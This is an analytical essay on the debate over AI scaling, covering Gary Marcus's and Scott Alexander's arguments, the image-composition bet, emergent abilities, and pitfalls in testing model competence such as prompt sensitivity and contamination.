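The best-known attempt to bridge the large gap between a falling loss and a thinking machine is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. As Gwern describes it, the strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which AI needs enormous computation but researchers must still invent and tune the parts one by one.

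Gwern argued that a network first learns letter frequencies and spelling, because they affect every line of text, and then associations between words. The remaining errors are in places where spelling and association don't help. His example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because *she* likes sweet things. If a network hasn't learned about gender and guesses between "he" and "she", the guess adds one bit of loss over the 73-character sentence, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it barely changes the average loss. Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in loss require learning about causes, motives and common sense. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought that the models were still more than 0.4 above that.

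He also answered the charge that networks only memorise. A network will memorise sums at first, he argued, because storing thousands of them takes less space than encoding the procedure for addition. But the web contains more sums than a network can store, so the most compact way to predict them all is to add. If that is right, the network learns a rule that works on numbers that were not in its training data, something Marcus said deep learning had trouble doing.

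Gwern himself had doubts about this argument, and said it had always felt to him like a magic trick. He thought it might take more text than exists, or that a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because the curves had not bent where he expected. But he overstated GPT-3's improvement when he wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second appears to be in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so the fall is about 25%, close to what the formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts. In 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that the curves still had not bent, although he expected the growth in parameters to pause because of DeepMind's correction.

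### Which abilities, and when?

In his own essay, Gwern answered the question of what larger models would learn with "I don't know." This is the main gap in the argument from scaling laws. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a network can lower it in many ways. It could save the same 0.02 bits by learning about Janelle or by learning more surnames. Kaplan and colleagues had said that someone still needed to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and they suspected that the smooth decline in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability.

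Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of such changes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some kinds of arithmetic, for example, models over a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, while still larger ones scored much higher. This gave advocates of scaling reason to think that a larger model may succeed where current ones fail completely, but they could not predict which failures scale would fix.

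Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 17%, and at 90% it gets 59%. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, the improvement was much smoother. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

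A model may be improving even while its all-or-nothing score stays flat, so a flat score is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. The jumps in score still matter, because someone doing accounts needs the whole total to be right, and 3% and 59% are very different for that purpose. Forecasting an ability from the loss would also require knowing how fast errors on that particular task fall and how many things have to go right together. In 2022 nobody knew this for everyday reasoning.

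### Scott Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that newer models no longer made many of the errors Marcus had listed. Then, in his June 2022 post "Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling", he considered whether such progress had to stop.

Alexander began by noting that GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. The human brain, by what he called the "irresponsible" estimate, has a hundred trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. If GPT-2 solved 20% of all the reasoning problems one might give a person and GPT-3 solved 40%, he saw no reason why a later GPT could not solve all of them. Marcus agreed that each model was better than the last, and he could not name a kind of problem that a larger model would never solve.

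This is a good objection to anyone who thinks GPT-3's failures settle the matter, but it is a weaker reason to expect success, because a rising score can level off at 70%. The scaling laws also weaken the comparison with the brain, because Alexander's trend was in parameters, and training data has to grow too. At Chinchilla's twenty tokens per parameter, a network with a hundred trillion parameters would need two quadrillion tokens, several thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

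Marcus said that the networks lacked a world model, and Alexander replied that world models may themselves be a deep kind of pattern matching that appears when a network is large and well trained. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% of them right, against 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would say that she lacked a part of the brain that adults have. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Luria with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man said he had seen only black ones and did not talk about what he had not seen.

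One child is a very small sample, and the peasant may have been declining to speculate rather than unable to reason. Still, the child's answers weaken one of Marcus's inferences. If a person with a world model can fail a quarter of the questions, failing them does not prove that GPT-3 lacked one. But the child's answers do not show that GPT-3 and the child failed for the same reason.

Alexander's case for scaling drew on the brain. When one area dies, another can often take over its work, which suggests to him that the areas start out fairly alike and that training makes them different. Humans also diverged from chimpanzees only about five million years ago, which is long enough to evolve a larger brain but perhaps too short to evolve a fundamentally new one. He granted that evolution builds a good deal into the brain, and he put the odds that scaled-up pattern matching could produce world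 models at only "close to 50-50". He objected that Marcus wrote as though the evidence had ruled it out.

Alexander then argued that he might not need this step, because language models could be powerful even if they do something quite unlike human thought. He imagined alien archaeologists who study the remains of a world conquered by some future GPT and conclude that it had only been matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar. Even if they were right, the world would still have been conquered. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter had expected that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would have enough general intelligence to find chess boring, but the program that eventually beat them could not even play checkers.

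So Marcus could be right about how language models work and still be wrong about what they will do. But the chess example supports this only for a narrow task with fixed rules. Whether a system without a proper world model could run a company or an army depends on how often it would meet situations that its patterns do not cover, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

### Marcus's reply

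Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had overstated his certainty. He had never claimed to prove that statistical AI was a dead end. He said that the scaling hypothesis had received a very expensive trial, and that the failures of the resulting systems were evidence for trying something else. Alexander seems to have accepted the correction, since his post now has "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted it as having "prove". The correction matters because Alexander's point that GPT-3 had not refuted scaling does not answer the weaker claim that GPT-3 was evidence against it.

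Marcus was less persuasive about the peasants and the child. Alexander had used human errors to question Marcus's diagnosis. Marcus objected that a machine should improve on human weaknesses, and that nobody could claim a system that makes arithmetic errors is AGI. That is a reasonable standard for AGI, but it does not defend the diagnosis.

Marcus's main empirical evidence was BIG-bench, whose 442 authors had just published their results. Some abilities improved as models grew and others did not, and Marcus called the ones that did not "the wall" he had written about in Nautilus. He quoted the paper's conclusion that progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". This was better evidence than his own prompts, because other people had chosen the tasks and run them on models of many sizes, but it was still evidence about the models of 2022. The organisers had asked for tasks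 that they believed were beyond the models of the day, and many of the sudden improvements that Wei and colleagues described were on BIG-bench tasks. A lack of improvement on a task might have marked a limit, or the models might not yet have been large enough to improve. Chinchilla had already beaten Gopher on 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks without using more computation.

Marcus also asked what would count as a new approach, which Alexander had left vague. Alexander had made predictions about models "based on" deep learning and about "descendants" of GPT-3. Marcus pointed out that a system that was half language model and half symbolic would fit those words, so both men could claim to have been right. He suggested that it would be a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system, such as one that could store explicit statements in a memory and look them up. He thought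 such a shift was very likely, but admitted that he could be right that one was needed and wrong about what it would be.

He also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could watch whole films, read whole novels, and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This commitment is more specific than any he had made about GPT-3, but it would not apply to a model that passed with the help of extra training methods or outside tools.

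### Pinker and Aaronson

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist with whom Marcus had done his doctoral research, soon joined the argument, as did Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson published their exchange in June as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

Pinker separated two questions that the others had treated as one: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. He was confident that the answer to the first is no. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, which he equated to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children do well after three years. This difference in training is weak evidence on the second question because, as Pinker noted, aeroplanes fly without working like birds. Much of Marcus's evidence about children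 and grammar concerns the first question, so even if all of it is correct, it doesn't show how far scaling will go.

Pinker also thought that "general intelligence" was a meaningless goal. He defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many kinds as there are goals and environments, and engineers should expect "better and better gadgets". Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, but offered the example of a program that outputs whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He thought that almost anyone would call this program superintelligent, and that nothing in principle forbids it if brains are a kind of computer.

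Pinker answered that Einstein was not a genius outside his own subject, and that searching a thousand times faster through the vast space of possible theories would hardly help. Aaronson correctly replied that he had given his imaginary program Einstein's talent for finding the right part of that space before adding the speed. Pinker's stronger objection was that theories need experiments, and that laboratories and clinical trials would not speed up along with the thinker. Aaronson's example also shows only that such a machine is possible. It gives no reason to think that training larger networks on text would produce one, and Aaronson did not claim that it did.

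Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the kinds of mistakes Marcus and Davis had found, though he allowed that they might. To support his view that GPT-3 merely extrapolates text, he said that nobody was using it to answer email or write an article, except as a demonstration. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, many people were doing both. Aaronson said that nobody knew whether larger models would stop making such mistakes. He was struck by how little Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities differed, given how heated the argument was. He expected to know far more by 2030, because larger models would by then have shown whether they could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises and avoid contradicting themselves, or even produce original mathematical proofs.

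## Did later models fix the failures Marcus listed?

A few days before he wrote about brains and world models, Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts on the newest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept improving since 2020. In *My Bet*, he judged that it answered five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed correctly, depending on how strictly one graded. He gave it 4.5 points out of six on prompts that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, where the new model still had him wear his bathing suit to court but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

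| Prompt (shortened) | Earlier answer | Answer in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more: the total is | GPT-2: "five trophies" | "three" |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's: where are they? | GPT-3 (2020): "I have a lot of clothes" | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's" |

Alexander concluded that, within a year or two, the next GPT model corrects each deficiency Marcus finds. By his own scoring that was an exaggeration, since two to four of GPT-2's nine failures remained more than two years later.

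Alexander disputed whether some of the answers Marcus listed were failures. The model had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". Alexander replied that Americans do not tell one another that they speak fluent English, so a speaker who mentions a language probably means another one. Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and rate AI output, gave five of Marcus's prompts to its own workers. Six of the fifteen who completed the story about the lawyer had him wear the bathing suit. Asked to continue a story about keys left in a pub, half the workers put the keys somewhere other than the pub.

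These results show that several of the prompts have no single right answer, but not that GPT-3 had answered as those people did. The workers who chose the bathing suit were mostly joking, and their jokes depend on knowing that a court would object ("What's the worst that can happen?"). In GPT-3's 2020 answer, a bailiff simply escorts the lawyer to the courtroom.

### What a second try can show

Davis found a flaw in Alexander's test. Alexander had rerun only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not "backsliding", in Marcus's report of the objection. The flaw matters because the same model may pass a prompt on one try and fail it on the next.

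Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 80 prompts. On the first run it will fail about 40. If a tester reruns only those 40 on the same model, about 20 will pass, so half of the recorded failures will look fixed. About 20 of the prompts that passed the first time would now fail, but the tester doesn't rerun those. With all 80 prompts included, the score would be about 40 on both runs.

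More generally, if $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer to prompt $i$, the share of failures that will seem repaired when nothing has changed is roughly

$$R = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

If every $p_i$ is one half, $R$ is also one half. If the model always passes some prompts and always fails the others, $R$ is zero. The size of the illusion therefore depends on how much the answers vary from one try to the next, and the 2020 GPT-3's answers varied a good deal. In Marcus and Davis's original tests, the same model passed 32 prompts at only one of the two randomness settings.

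If a model had a 50% chance of getting each prompt right and had not improved, it would still get at least four of Alexander's six right about 34% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of progress. The nine GPT-2 prompts are better evidence. A model with a 50% chance on each would get five or more right half the time, but GPT-2's chance was probably lower. When Marcus asked it about the languages of five less obvious places, it got one right. With a 20% chance on each prompt, it would have got five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time.

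A fair retest would use the full set of prompts, including those the earlier model answered correctly, and run each one several times on both models to compare success rates. It would also need new variants, because a prompt published in a magazine may be in the next model's training data. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's and was satisfied that OpenAI had not added the answers by hand, but he did not publish those examples.

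On 7 June 2022, Davis and Marcus published *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, which gives the newer GPT-3's answers to 80 of their prompts, each run once. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Some old successes had become failures. One prompt asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. The 2020 model had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. In another prompt, a walker sees the Masonic lodge. She realised in the 2020 answer that she had overshot her turning, but the 2022 answer told her to keep going north. All four prompts about an astronaut watching an eclipse still failed. Davis and Marcus explained that developers release a new model if it does better on average, and that nobody checks whether each old success survives.

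Their rerun makes Alexander's six prompts look lucky, but the rise from 45% to 50% probably understates the improvement. The 2020 figure combines runs at temperature zero, 59% of which succeeded, with more random runs, 31% of which succeeded. The 2022 runs used a temperature of 0.7, which is also fairly random, so 31% is the closer comparison. The grading was also strict. In one answer, a diner with no spoon for his soup sensibly asked the waiter for one, but the answer failed because it went on to suggest a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus themselves reported that bizarre answers had become much rarer and the errors subtler. In 2020, at temperature zero, the person drinking cranberry juice came to harm whatever was mixed into it. In 2022, the drinker spat out the juice with bleach in it, and the juice with grape juice in it would "probably be fine", but suntan lotion had no apparent effect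 on the drink.

GPT-4 did better. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong from soon after the model's release in March 2023, it correctly answered all fifteen of the prompts Alexander had used. An unchanged model with an even chance on each prompt would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Memorisation is harder to rule out. Readers objected that the prompts were by then famous. One replied, mistakenly, that the blog posts about them contained only wrong answers; Alexander had printed many right ones with ticks beside them. Someone in the same discussion reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is some evidence against memorisation, but a couple of prompts is very few, and the fifteen leave out most of the original set. Better evidence for the models of 2025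 and 2026 comes from pictures.

### The image bet

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, could draw spheres, cubes and pyramids, but if a user asked for a red sphere on a blue cube it often mixed up the colours or the positions. Researchers call the ability to build a whole out of its parts, in the arrangement that a description specifies, compositionality. Marcus had long treated it as the test that neural networks fail. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of DALL-E 2's problems. One of his readers, who wrote under the name Vitor, answered that they came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that Alexander was being naive. In June 2022 the two bet $100 on how the best image model would handle five scenes on 1 June 2025:

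- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw each scene ten times, and a scene counted as a success if at least one picture was correct in every detail. Alexander needed three successes, and Gwern would settle any disagreement. DALL-E 2 did not succeed on any of the scenes.

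Allowing ten tries per scene made the bet much easier to win than it sounds. If a model drew each scene correctly only once in fourteen tries on average, and the tries were independent, it would have a 52% chance of at least one good picture of a given scene, and a slightly better than even chance of succeeding on three scenes. The bet therefore tested capability but barely tested reliability. In a comment under Marcus's article on the bet, a commenter who is evidently Vitor admits that counting only the best picture made the task too easy, and that he had noticed this soon after agreeing to the terms.

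Alexander claimed victory in September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts through Imagen, the company's unreleased image model, replacing the people with robots because Imagen would not generate human figures. Alexander counted the cat, llama and basketball images as correct, though for the basketball image he had to accept a robot in a small hat as a farmer.

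Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI asked ten of its workers to grade the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. When other people saw only the pictures and had to guess the prompts, nobody mentioned a cathedral. With the official count at one of five, Alexander withdrew his claim.

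In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) added statistical objections. Five scenes are a tiny sample, and Alexander had tried several models and announced the best one's result, which raises the chance that a good score is luck. (Marcus wrote that there were five models, but there were four because Alexander had forgotten to test Midjourney.) Marcus pointed to a larger test by other researchers, Winoground, in which a model must match two pictures to two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models its designers tested did much better than chance. Alexander accepted much of the criticism about small samples but maintained that Imagen was "some evidence" for his view.

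In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models. Midjourney scored zero, and DALL-E 3 scored two of five, for the cat and the farmer. The official score counts those two equally, although nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures were correct and only two of its ten farmer pictures were. None of its llamas had a bell on its tail, and none of its ravens had a key.

Late in 2024 someone tried Google's Imagen 3. Alexander gave it three of five, which would have been just enough to win his bet, though no outside grader confirmed the score. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, another LessWrong post, gave the same model four of five after only four pictures per scene. The scores differ because the graders disagreed about whether the fox was wearing lipstick.

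The final test was less ambiguous. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on 1 June 2025, each on its first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. Gwern was hardly neutral, having forecast in 2022 that image models would overcome such faults, but the result was not close, and Marcus accepted it too.

Alexander then tried a harder prompt. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get everything right. It had handled most of these elements separately, so it seems to have had trouble keeping track of them all at once. Alexander compared it to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of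 a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

### Particular errors and the general fault

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that it settled anything larger. He had written in 2022 that what mattered was whether "the general phenomena" recur, not whether a model still fails "the specific strings" that he and Davis had tried. He argued that a developer can train a model on any known problem without giving it a general solution. To show this, he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. On the first try, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

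Alexander had already accepted this reasoning in his 2022 post, using the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. If a user said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA would say "Hello" back and start again. A programmer could easily fix that, but it would still be fair to say that the improved ELIZA had nothing like human intelligence, so fixing a single error is little evidence of what a system is capable of.

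But repairs can cover more than single examples. DALL-E 2 could not spell, and any sign or label in its pictures was likely to be gibberish. In *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* (2022), Gwern argued that this had ordinary technical causes. By mid-2026 he reported that several image generators produced large amounts of accurate text. No developer could have trained a model on every sentence a user might want on a sign, so this fixed a whole kind of error. Gwern also offered an explanation for the jumbled scenes. DALL-E 2 processed its prompts with a very small network that compressed each description into a fixed-size code, which did not record which colour belonged to which object. He expected that replacing this network with a proper language model would help a great deal. If he was right, engineers can know how to remove the cause of a fault even when it affects every complicated scene.

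Davis's own results also show improvement. In November 2024 he asked ChatGPT for pictures of animals and objects with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, and for eleven of his prompts it failed to produce a correct picture in three tries. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that by July 2025 ChatGPT failed on only four of the eleven, plus one new prompt, and that most of its wrong pictures were much closer to the request than before.

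A later model has also handled Marcus's best-known image example. In 2022 he described how DALL-E had trouble distinguishing a horse riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse. In *Image generation* (June 2025), he still thought that the "deep language understanding" Google had promised had not arrived. In 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Because this is a single picture that someone chose to share, it shows that the model can draw such a scene but not how often it succeeds.

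### What would count against the general claim?

In June 2022 Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could still find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, provided it was basically the same architecture with more data. He conceded that it might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected a day of questioning to turn up many problems. Since both sides predicted the same result, the bet could not help settle their dispute. If a few dozen wrong answers in a day were enough to win, Marcus could have won the same bet about most people.

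Pinker suggested that the challenges were never meant as bets or benchmarks on which Marcus and Davis had to rest their case, but as scientific probes of how the models work. That is a reasonable description, but it does not make the successes irrelevant. Let $H$ be the claim that a model lacks a world model. Then

$$P(H) = P(H\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}) + P(H\mid\text{pass})\,P(\text{pass})$$

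The present probability of Marcus's diagnosis, $H$, is an average of what it would be after a failure and after a success. If a failure would raise it, a success must lower it. Marcus therefore cannot count the wrong dry-cleaning answer of 2020 as evidence for his diagnosis and the correct answer of 2022 as no evidence at all. He can say that the correct answer is weak evidence because a model might have memorised it, which is a good reply for a famous prompt but a poor one for a prompt that nobody had published.

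To count against the general claim, models would have to succeed on new problems, from categories fixed in advance, at a rate that can be compared with people's. Marcus supplied the categories in 2022: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and avoiding non sequiturs. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of GPT-4 concluded that if these problems are hard for language models and will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a test on which models keep doing badly year after year. Alexander asked whether a language model could beat a ten-year-old at questions of this kind, and gave a 66% chance that one would make few or no embarrassing errors on them before 2030.

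Marcus has also implicitly proposed a measure, the time a skilled critic needs to find a mistake that a teenager would notice. In July 2025 he found half a dozen such mistakes by GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he wrote that this would be much harder with real AGI. The time can be recorded for each new model and for people. If it grew from minutes to days on unpublished prompts, that would count against him even if the critic always found a mistake eventually. He predicted that such mistakes would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

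## What does one answer show about a system's ability?

A critic can show that a model makes silly mistakes by finding half a dozen in an hour. It is harder to show that the model lacks an ability, because a system may have an ability and still fail a test of it. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had this problem, and Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people who test machines should borrow their methods.

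### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when a test calls on that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" performs badly but still knows the verb. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity. Researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected them to fall.

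A fair test can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with human children. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar for combining them. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

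Machines provide examples of both. Some image-recognition networks, which must pick from a fixed list of labels, label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would do this unprompted, but when Firestone and a colleague gave people a short list from the same set of labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. In another study, researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance on this task, which people find trivial, and Firestone could find no superficial handicap that explained the failure.

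Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence, which is close to capability, as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material. They complain that researchers readily suspect language models of something like cheating when the models succeed, but rarely look for an equivalent of nerves when the models fail.

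One such equivalent is a test that demands an ability besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and also asked the models which sentence was better. The models often did better when their probabilities were compared. To answer the question, a model has to be able to report a judgment about grammar as well as grasp the grammar itself.

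### Looking for a better prompt

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. It may take a reworded prompt, worked examples, tools or further training. Gwern (2020) summed up the case for it soon after GPT-3 appeared: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that when GPT-3 failed at a task, he nearly always found a different prompt and settings that worked.

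Both halves of his sentence need qualifying. A success proves knowledge only if the prompt did not give away the answer and the model did not just guess it. Someone who tries five wordings of a yes-or-no question on a model that guesses at random will get at least one right answer about 97% of the time. Failures can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though they don't prove it. If they weren't evidence, nobody could say that GPT-2 was unable to write an operating system.

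Repeated failures are also weaker evidence when they are not independent. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature zero, GPT-3 may give the same wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always be right when the software generated several answers and kept the best-ranked one. Ten runs at temperature zero therefore count as one observation, which is a good reason to try a second setting, as Marcus and Davis did.

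Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) how much an ordinary test can underestimate a model's ability. A 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model wrote out its working and solved 78.7%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports how the same model did on these problems with other phrases, including one that a program found by searching.

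| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Eight other problems with their answers | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| A longer sentence found by a program | 82.0% |
| Eight other problems with the working written out | 93.0% |

A model of this kind does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it must solve the whole problem within that limit. If it writes out the steps, it can do more computation at each one and use its earlier results, much as a person can with pen and paper. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. Its wrong answers to the bare questions, when it had to answer at once, did not show that it was unable to solve them.

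Marcus and Davis had objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Kojima and colleagues partly answered this by using one sentence, unchanged, on twelve tests. The sentence helped a great deal with most problems that take several steps, but made little difference to one-step sums. It did not help with common sense, and on one test of everyday knowledge the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

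Marcus was suspicious of the new trick and sent it to Davis, who found an example of that weakness within minutes. Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3's response included a few hours for burying the cow and nine months for the birth of a new one, and its final answer was that the cow would be alive again in nine months.

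This was Davis's first try, and it supports Marcus's suspicion that the trick's value depends on the kind of problem. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge that death is permanent. The question presupposes that the cow will live again, and GPT-3's answer may have followed that premise, as InstructGPT's did when the question presupposed that Columbus arrived in 2015. GPT-3 might have answered no if asked directly whether dead cows come back to life. Marcus could fairly reply that knowledge is of little use if a misleading question can suppress it.

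A prompt that encourages a model to reject bad premises may cause other errors. Davis tried one that let GPT-3 answer nonsense with "Yo be real" and other questions with "I don't know". GPT-3 then labeled three meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to several easy ones. In a rerun of some of the questions without that option, it got those easy ones wrong, so its "I don't know" answers were partly justified. Anyone who credits a model with its successes under a special prompt should also count the failures that the prompt causes.

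### A five-year-old's mistakes

People also get questions wrong that they could have answered correctly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used a five-year-old's mistakes to defend GPT-3. The child scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. Those scores match 11 and 9.5 out of the fifteen prompts he had used before, so the gap was probably one and a half answers. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in either direction.

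Besides relying on one child, the comparison used questions that Marcus and Davis had written to trip up language models. Questions written to trip up small children might have put GPT-3 well ahead. Firestone describes a similar problem in research on vision. People abruptly lose the ability to recognise an object in a patch of a photograph once the patch shrinks below a certain size, while a network's ability seemed to decline gradually when researchers tested it on patches chosen to suit people. When other researchers chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy fell just as sharply as people's.

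A sound comparison of people with a machine needs a properly designed study of both. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, for instance, that people get tired and cannot set aside what they already know, while an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely. Testing real people also guards against "anthropofabulation", the term used in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

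Adults make mistakes of this kind too. Alexander's example was a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken woman with strong political views. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Few would conclude that these people cannot understand that a group is at least as large as any part of it. A tester can check whether a model's mistake is similar by asking the question more plainly and seeing whether the mistake goes away.

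### Right answers from memory

Right answers can mislead too, because a model may have seen the question and its answer during training, which researchers call contamination. It may also rely on a shallow cue, for example by favouring common words on a test where the right answers happen to be common words.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, reports a possible sign of contamination in models' results on a mathematics competition for American students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, so the later one was probably no harder. The models did worse on it, possibly because the older questions, or discussions of them, were in their training data.

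The usual remedy is to alter the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, then filled in each template 50 times, under conditions that kept the answers sensible. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test. The reasoning needed for each question stayed the same across versions.

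21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more than changing the names did. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o but larger for several small models, such as Gemma2-9B. Contamination would explain this pattern, though the original numbers may also have been slightly easier to work with.

A drop does not mean that the ability is fake. Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of the original questions and can solve a share $a$ of questions it has never seen. Its score on the originals will be

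$$s = m + (1-m)\,a$$

If a system scores 90% on the original questions and 84% on altered versions, then by this formula it has memorised 37.5% of the originals. But it can still solve 84% of new questions of the same kind, which is the better measure of its ability.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed that each model's score varied among the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model had an 85% chance of solving each question, whatever the names and numbers, its 50 scores would still spread over about 16 points by chance. The variation therefore shows that the models were unreliable, but not that particular numbers caused their errors.

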